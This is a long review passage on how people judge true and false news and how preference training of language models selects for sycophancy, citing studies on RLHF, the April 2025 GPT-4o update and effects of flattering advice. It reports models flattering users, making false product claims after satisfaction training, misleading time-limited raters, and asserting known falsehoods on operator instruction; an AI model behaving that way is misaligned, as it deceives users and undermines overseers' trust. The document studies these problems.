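Daniel Gilbert's experiments with invented word meanings seemed to show that people accept a statement first and check it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that his participants had no reason to care what the words meant. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. If people check mainly what matters to them, they may not check much of what they scroll past.

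People also consider whether a speaker is competent and honest. Even three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before and who seem kind. This helps them catch known liars and careless friends, but tracking how reliable each person is on each subject takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In one study, trustworthiness ratings of faces seen for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People are also bad at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. Online, the person who shares a false story is often an honest friend who knows no more about it than the reader does.

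The third check is to weigh the reasons a speaker gives, which readers cannot do with a bare headline because it gives none. Sperber and colleagues argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to judge theirs. This would explain why people reasoning alone tend to find support for what they already think. That tendency should do less harm when people disagree, because each can look for flaws in the other's case. In a group where everyone agrees, there may be nobody to raise objections. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a movement that did not welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend its officially public meetings.

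*Not Born Yesterday* (Hugo Mercier, 2020) argues that people are much less gullible than most commentators think and that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. One of its examples is Pizzagate, the 2016 rumour that senior Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Most people who said they believed it did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review, but one man took a rifle there and fired it. False beliefs about vaccines may have affected what many more people did, so the argument works better for some beliefs than for others.

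### How well people tell true news from false

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 publications, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news (d = 1.12, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.22), and this difference was about three times the estimated effect of repeating a statement once. Where individual answers were available, about 80% of participants rated true news higher than false news on average.

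People erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news (d = 0.32). On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), they rated true news 0.60 and false news 0.36 on average, so they were off by 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news.

Pfänder and Altay think that doubting true news may do more damage overall than believing false news, because people see far more true news. For example, if a reader sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and doubts 40% of the true ones and believes 36% of the false ones, they will doubt 38 true stories and believe about two false ones. But believing one dangerous falsehood can do more harm than doubting many unimportant truths.

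People tend to answer "true" when judging trivia but are warier of news, perhaps because they trust journalists less or because many experiments present headlines as social media posts. Scepticism was stronger in studies that showed headlines with pictures than in studies that showed only text, although photographs make trivia more believable. The pictures may not be the reason, because the news studies also differed in other ways.

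The choice of headlines matters more. Most studies used false headlines that fact-checkers had already investigated. Three papers, with 10,170 American participants, instead used headlines collected automatically soon after publication. Their participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing the headlines. The general leaning towards doubt may therefore result from how researchers usually choose false news. Discernment may also be lower when people are scrolling and nobody has asked them to think about accuracy.

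People told true news from false about equally well whether or not the news suited their politics. But they were much more sceptical of news that didn't, with a scepticism score of 0.58 compared with −0.20 for news that did, where a negative score means a leaning towards belief. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike but not gullible about news they like. The second conclusion is less secure, because the interval for news that suited people's politics runs from −0.42 to 0.01 and only just includes zero.

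### Who sees false news

Most people may also see little false news. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied the accounts of registered American voters and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. People who engaged most with these sources tended to be older, conservative and very interested in political news. Across the political spectrum, people got most of their political news from mainstream outlets.

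In their 2024 review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is generally low and is concentrated in a small minority with strong motives to look for it. If so, much false news reaches people who already agree with it. It may spread quickly among them and then stall once they have all seen it, because other people don't pass it on.

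A small minority of a large population is still many people, and some may act on what they read. Measured exposure also depends on what counts as false news. Grinberg and colleagues classified sources rather than individual stories, so a misleading article in a respected newspaper counted as ordinary news.

### True stories that mislead

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how much such articles matter. They first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine stories changed intentions to get vaccinated against Covid-19. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links shared on Facebook in early 2021, and combined those predictions with view counts.

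Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines, but they received only about 0.3% of the views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that the flagged stories lowered intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while the unflagged stories lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

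One of the most viewed stories was a Chicago Tribune report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. The story could pass a check of its facts and source, because the doctor had died and health officials were investigating. Readers also needed to know how many such deaths to expect by coincidence. Slightly under 1% of Americans die each year, so among 10 million people with average health, about 3,400 would die within any two weeks even if a vaccine had no effect.

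The 46-fold figure is a model's estimate based on intentions that people stated in surveys, and it doesn't measure how many people went unvaccinated. But the gap in view counts was so large that flagged stories would have needed a far greater effect per view to do as much harm.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

If people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a psychological need or keep them in good standing with their group, facts should do little to change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address the particular evidence that convinced each believer. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, then had the language model GPT-4 Turbo argue against it in three rounds of conversation.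 A control group talked to the model about something else.

On a 100-point scale, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did in the first experiment (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief fell by about a fifth from its starting level, after conversations that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. In the first experiment, belief had not significantly recovered after ten days or two months. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the estimated effect would still have been 12.7 points.

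According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's evaluated claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. But a model could use the same skills to argue for a falsehood, and models trained to persuade may become less accurate.

In 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released on 29 September, reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. More exact figures, such as the 16.8 points, come from the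 original version and may have changed slightly.

Replications also support the main result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect did not depend on people knowing they were talking to an AI.

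*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the result to a much older prejudice. The team included all three of the original researchers. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that conversations also worked soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when a model had much less evidence to use.

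Ordinary corrections have a weaker record. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín found no significant effect of debunking on belief in misinformation about science, and Hu, Lu and Yang reproduced the main result from the original data in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*. This fits Costello and colleagues' explanation, although the studies covered different beliefs and used different methods.

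The conversations strongly suggest that conspiracy believers can respond to evidence, but they do not show that motives are unimportant. In the first experiment, nearly three-quarters of those who argued with the model still rated their theory at or above the midpoint of the scale afterwards. Among people who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was only 5.8 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 11.4. A strong motive could explain the small effect, but so could having more evidence to give up.

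The conversations were also private. People who believe something partly to stay in good standing with their group might find it easier to change their minds when the group isn't watching. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI and institutions more, which suggests that participants' view of the source still mattered.

Getting people to have such a conversation may be harder than persuading them once it starts. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined a public website that offered the same kind of conversation. Most of its more than 30,000 visitors did not finish. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of the theory they had described and 17% became more certain. These results are poor evidence of how well the conversations would work on committed believers, because the study had no control group, some visitors never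 believed their theory, and 68% of those who gave their politics leaned Democratic.

### What remains of the selection argument

Epistemic vigilance gives truth more influence over what spreads than the selection argument might suggest. People can usually tell true news from the kind of false news that fact-checkers investigate, and most people seem to see little of that false news. Good evidence can weaken even long-held beliefs.

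However, the headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues showed that the checks do much more to prevent false belief than to prevent sharing, so people may still pass on a claim they recognise as false.

Vigilance can also change what spreads without making it more informative. Suppose 100 people see each share of a story, and people share only what they believe. If half of them believe an outright falsehood and 1.5% of those believers share it, its R is 100 × 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.75, and it dies out. If 90% believe a true but misleading version and 1.2% of those believers share it, its R is 100 × 0.9 × 0.012 = 1.08, and it spreads. Believers are less likely to share the misleading version, but there are enough of them to keep it spreading.

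The selection argument therefore explains why people believe outright falsehoods less well than it explains why some believable stories do better than others. The checks offer little protection against stories that people find plausible and that are exciting, flattering or easy to understand, but leave out what a reader would need to judge them.

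## How training on human approval selects for the same qualities

Preference training steers a language model towards answers that people approve of, much as sharing selects stories, so it can favour polish, confidence and agreement as well as accuracy. The best-studied result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

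### From people's choices to a model's answers

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

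Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the rewards matters. If two answers are otherwise similar and raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20.

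When developers adjust the language model, they also penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour, since it could otherwise drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the model originally agrees with the user half the time. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4, and the model agrees 88% of the time. At β = 0.05, it multiplies them by about 55, and the model agrees 98% of the time.

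At β = 1, the model would agree 55% of the time, as often as raters prefer agreement. Setting β to 0.1 multiplies the model's starting odds of agreeing by the raters' odds of 1.22 ten times. Small differences in sharing rates compound in the same way, but there the number of multiplications depends on how many rounds of sharing have passed, while here it depends on the developers' choice of β.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 1% of the time, perhaps because it reliably knows the answer, the same training raises agreement to 7% at β = 0.1 and 36% at β = 0.05. Real training only approximates this formula, so the percentages illustrate how a weak preference can grow, not how any particular model will behave.

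### What raters reward besides correctness

Raters tend to like long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the gain in reward during training came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so this preference isn't always a mistake, but padding can earn the same reward.

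In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones.

People can also approve of polished arguments that don't deserve it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge answers within a time limit. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a long text and by 18.3% for programming problems.

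None of these studies measured processing fluency, and a longer answer takes more effort to read. But raters can judge length, confidence and polish quickly, while checking a fact takes time. Nguyen's argument about clarity applies here too, because a rater with many answers to compare has to stop checking at some point.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that matching the user's beliefs was also one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer, even after they allowed for truthfulness. They had GPT-4 describe the qualities of answers in about 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected, then tested which qualities predicted people's choices.

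The raters in that data had written the prompts themselves, so the "user's beliefs" were usually their own. They may have preferred agreement because they thought the agreeing answer was right, much as people rate headlines that fit their views as more accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest this explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and also suggest that raters may like answers that seem supportive. They predict that training will produce more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

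Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) had already shown, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, that models adapt to what users reveal about themselves. They began each prompt with a short biography that showed the user's politics or other views, then asked for the model's opinion. Larger models were more likely to agree with the user. On questions about philosophy and about research on language technology, the largest models matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so matching the user wasn't necessarily an error, but it gave people group-confirming content.

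### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise it. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and raters who notice the mistake prefer a correction 90% of the time, while those who don't notice prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. If one rater in nine notices, raters choose the two answers equally often. Training makes the model agree more if fewer notice, and correct people more if more do.

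Raters who know a little about a subject can therefore prevent a lot of sycophancy, but raters will know least about difficult subjects. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. On the hardest ones, it scored a well-written sycophantic answer higher than a helpful correction almost half the time.

Shapira and colleagues worked out more generally when training increases sycophancy. Weak training (large β) increases it if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With strong training, a few very appealing answers can matter more than the average.

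For example, suppose every correction gets a reward of 0. Of the agreeing answers, 95% get −0.1, and the other 5%, which are unusually well written, get 0.5. On average, agreement gets a lower reward than correction. A model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree slightly less often after weak training (49% of the time at β = 1). After stronger training, at β = 0.1, it will agree 89% of the time, nearly always with one of the well-written answers. Developers who checked only the average rewards would expect training to make this model more truthful.

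Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The figure was slightly higher when the user had challenged a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?"

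They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which has a similar effect to training. Choosing from more answers led to more sycophancy on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

These results support the explanation, but the reward models still favoured correction for most prompts. The results count against the stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that sycophancy is a structural feature of asking people which answer is better, and that no amount of such data can remove it. More ratings from the same people won't remove a bias they share, but raters with more time, expertise or access to sources could produce a different reward, even if they answered the same question.

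Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example with an even split, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at 50%. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size prevents training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the result of training as little as possible. The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the model started with, and it requires a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses something false. Detection is hard when an answer only hints at agreement or leaves out facts that contradict the false belief.

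### A shopping assistant trained to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to the truth. In the main test, an assistant advised a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The cheapest product would please the customer most if it had the feature, and the researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether it did. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

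| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

By the measures used for human judgement, the model's discernment (d′) fell from 2.3 to 1.5 after training, and its general leaning (c) moved from about 0 to −1.2, a strong lean towards saying yes. These figures count claiming the feature as a hit when the product had it and as a false alarm when the product lacked it. The trained model still claimed the feature more often when the product had it, so Liang and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the model largely indifferent to the truth.

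Training seems to have changed what the model reported more than what it could work out. Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave each option to estimate its beliefs. After training, its claims to customers followed these estimates much less closely.

Satisfaction rose at the same time, and more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating. The researchers also counted paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. In the shopping scenarios, paltering increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. A language model did the counting. It matched the majority's judgement 70% to 90% of the time, though people often disagreed about which answers were misleading.

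The effect was much smaller outside the shop. In a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, four types of misleading language increased by 8% to 10%, and by 4% to 10% on political questions. The large figures come from a setting where an honest answer often disappoints the customer, who can't check a false one before rating it. They show that training for satisfaction can have a large effect, but they probably overstate its effect on a general-purpose assistant.

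### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

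OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

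An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can reverse which answers training favors. Suppose the main signal gives correcting answers an advantage of 0.3, while users' ratings give agreeing answers an advantage of 0.5. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, correcting answers have a net advantage of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. If they make up 40%, agreeing answers have a net advantage of 0.02. At β = 0.1, a model that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing 35% of the time under the first weighting and 55% under the second.

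The people pressing these buttons were rating answers to their own prompts, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy. Someone who describes a quarrel and then rates the answer is judging whether it took their side, and has more at stake than a hired rater who reads the same conversation.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none that it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give different users the old and new versions and compare their reactions, and people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The A/B tests weren't an independent check, because they measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

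This is unusually direct evidence from a widely used product, but it comes from the company's own early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once and said that each had looked beneficial individually. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much users' ratings contributed to the problem.

### How sycophantic models are now

Companies now test models for sycophancy before release. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for its predecessor. Anthropic uses Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and another scores the conversation. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that the score runs from 1 to 10 and combines how often a behaviour occurs with how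 serious it is, and that lower scores are better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. However, Anthropic's expert testers found that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to give in when users pushed back.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes pre-release tests, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can also be too critical. A model that finds fault with every plan would do well on a test that looked only for flattery.

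Newer models can still be worse in related ways. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. The instructions came from system prompts, which businesses use to set up a model, so it was obeying an operator more than agreeing with a user. But in both cases the model gives someone the answer they want instead of the one its information supports.

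Outside researchers have reported high rates of sycophancy in older models, though the rates vary widely between tests. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. It also cites work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who showed models moral conflicts from each side's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it wasn't in the wrong.

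In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine and classed 58% of cases as sycophantic. But the challenge led the model to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in only 15%. A model should sometimes change its answer, so how often it does so is a poor measure of sycophancy unless the test also records which answer was correct.

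The companies' results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. These results aren't directly comparable with the older independent ones, because the tests use different prompts and definitions. When a language model does the scoring, the score also depends on that model's judgement, and a model that tends to favour polite agreement could miss some sycophancy in other models.

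### How far the parallel with sharing goes

Preference training and sharing both favour whatever people respond to, but they work on different things.

| | Spread between people | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Posts, headlines and versions of a story | Different answers to the same prompt |
| What selects | Viewers' decisions to share, and ranking by predicted reactions | Raters' choices, and a reward model that predicts them |
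| What gets copied | The post, or what someone remembers of it | The tendency to write answers of that kind |
| What strengthens small differences | More rounds of sharing | Stronger training, with a smaller β |
| What limits the process | People's checks, and running out of new viewers | Accurate raters, and the penalty for moving away from the original model |

A reward model resembles the software that ranks a feed, since both predict people's reactions and favour whatever should get a good one. The language model is more like the Twitter users in Brady and colleagues' study of outrage, who learned from likes what to post. But one round of preference training can affect the answers that millions of people receive.

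The largest difference from social media is that most answers are private. People share political posts partly to show others which side they are on, but a user who reads an answer alone has no audience. Attacks on political opponents should therefore bring a model less approval than they bring a politician on social media. Hired raters also have little reason to show loyalty to their group, and a company can tell them what to look for.

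Even in private, people can enjoy hearing that they are right, so they still have a reason to prefer group-confirming answers. A model can also give each user a different answer, while a post has to appeal to many people at once and so usually takes one side. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can favour agreement with people on both sides of the same issue, and a model trained on it could confirm the views of rival groups without consistently leaning towards either.

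It is less clear whether training on approval favors emotionally arousing content. Much of the evidence that arousal increases sharing concerns the decision to send something to others, which a private conversation doesn't require. The GPT-4o update did fuel users' anger, but OpenAI describes this as part of a wider tendency to validate whatever people felt. That suggests the model matched the user's mood, which might be calm, more than it stirred people up.

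Privacy also removes one of the checks on false news. People who share it risk losing others' trust, but someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering falsehood doesn't, because nobody else sees the rating.

### Do models just imitate people?

People flatter and agree with each other in writing, so a model could pick up these habits from human text before anyone rates its answers. Perez and colleagues found that models with no preference training were about as sycophantic as models with a lot of it, which supports this. Sharma and colleagues found that a model was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that this training increased some kinds of sycophancy more than others.

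Imitation could also explain why models favour emotional and threatening content. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five experiments in which people had retold stories to one another. They asked ChatGPT to summarise a story, then to summarise its own summary, and so on. Like people, it tended to keep content that was negative, threatening, social, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically impossible, and lose the rest.

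The experiment shows that a model can favour such content even when nobody is rating its summaries or rewarding it for what it keeps. It doesn't show where the tendency came from, because ChatGPT had already gone through preference training. To find out, researchers could repeat the experiment with the same model before and after that training. If both versions kept the same details, imitation would be the better explanation.

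Imitation doesn't explain changes that occur during later training. The shopping assistant made far more false claims after training for satisfaction. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o by training it further after it had learned to predict text, so the April version's behaviour probably didn't come from that text.

The formula for preference training includes both influences, because it multiplies an answer's original probability, which comes largely from human writing, by a factor that depends on approval. At β = 0.1, the weak preference for agreement in the first example would raise the rate of agreement from 20% to 65% in one model and from 70% to 95% in another. Both trained models agree often, but training accounts for most of the agreement only in the first model.

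## What agreeable and fluent answers do to the people who read them

Experiments suggest that people often fail to recognize sycophancy in the answers they read. They tend to rate agreeable answers more highly than critical ones, and a single conversation can change what they intend to do. There is less evidence about the effects of months of use, or about whether agreeable answers leave people worse off.

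### Advice about a quarrel

A model can flatter someone while contradicting them. If a person writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with the statement but approves of the person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they tested its effects in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans.

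In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and others vote on who was in the wrong. In all four, the voters had blamed the person telling the story. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

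The table shows how many points higher or lower ratings were with the sycophantic replies than with the critical ones, on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
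| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew far more about those conflicts than a short description could convey.

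A warm, informal tone did not change how replies affected people's judgement of the conflict. Telling people that a reply came from a person rather than an AI did not change this either, although they trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person. The sycophantic replies had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest".

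These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a later team that included Cheng and Lee, did use one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a neutral one that presented several points of view. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic model blamed the other person in the conflict no more than the neutral group did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

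The two results don't contradict each other, because blame is different from willingness to apologise. But the second result makes it more likely that much of the difference in the first study came from criticism prompting people to apologise when they otherwise wouldn't have. More apologies may not always have been better, either. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so the critical model may have persuaded some people to apologise for things they had been right to do.

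### More agreeable than whom?

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with people on three sets of material and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often.

| Material | Number | How often models affirmed the user | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the voters had blamed | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
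| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | None given |

The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the 48 appears to be the gap in percentage points between models and people. If so, models affirmed about 87% of users asking for general advice, more than twice the 39% that people affirmed.

Those percentages leave out answers that took no clear position. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on about 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that models were still more sycophantic than people when the researchers also counted implicit approval. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

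The human answers came from highly voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. The figure for the second set is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the post's author. Some voters presumably sided with the author, so comparing a model's single answers with a majority verdict exaggerates the difference.

In July 2026 *Science* published Shaoshuai Meng's letter about the study, titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison with people. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's argument that online comments and expert advice may not reflect how people behave in real social situations, where they are also likely to be sycophantic. For example, a friend who hears one side of a quarrel may well be more supportive than a stranger on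 Reddit.

Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on what people use a model for. They had compared models with people who had no stake in the quarrel because users often treat AI as a neutral source. Their results also held when they used judgements from paid online workers. They left open whether friends would differ from models more or less than strangers do.

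If friends turned out to be as agreeable as models, the 49% figure would overstate how unusual models are. The effects of sycophantic replies in the three experiments would not change, because those experiments compared two kinds of reply and did not use the human figures.

### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to use a warmer tone can change what it tells people, even if the tone of a given reply doesn't change how they respond to it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. Nobody rated the models' answers during this training, so it tested the effect of training for style rather than for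 approval.

The original and warm models answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across the ordinary questions was 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

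The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. Anger and happiness did not clearly change this gap, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points.

When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, and it grew to 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

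Warmth training did not make the models less capable in general. Four of the five did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest did worse only on the knowledge test. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses, their error rates changed little or fell. Instructing a model to be warm had effects similar to those of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

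These checks make it unlikely that just any further training would have had the same effect. But the researchers defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the models may have learned to validate users directly. A model trained to be kind without validating everything might do better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but they have not tested this.

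Their results also give reason to doubt that a pleasant tone is harmless. The experiments on quarrels varied the tone of each reply separately from its content, but a company that trains a model to sound warmer may change both. These results suggest that someone who is sad and mistaken is among the people most likely to get a worse answer.

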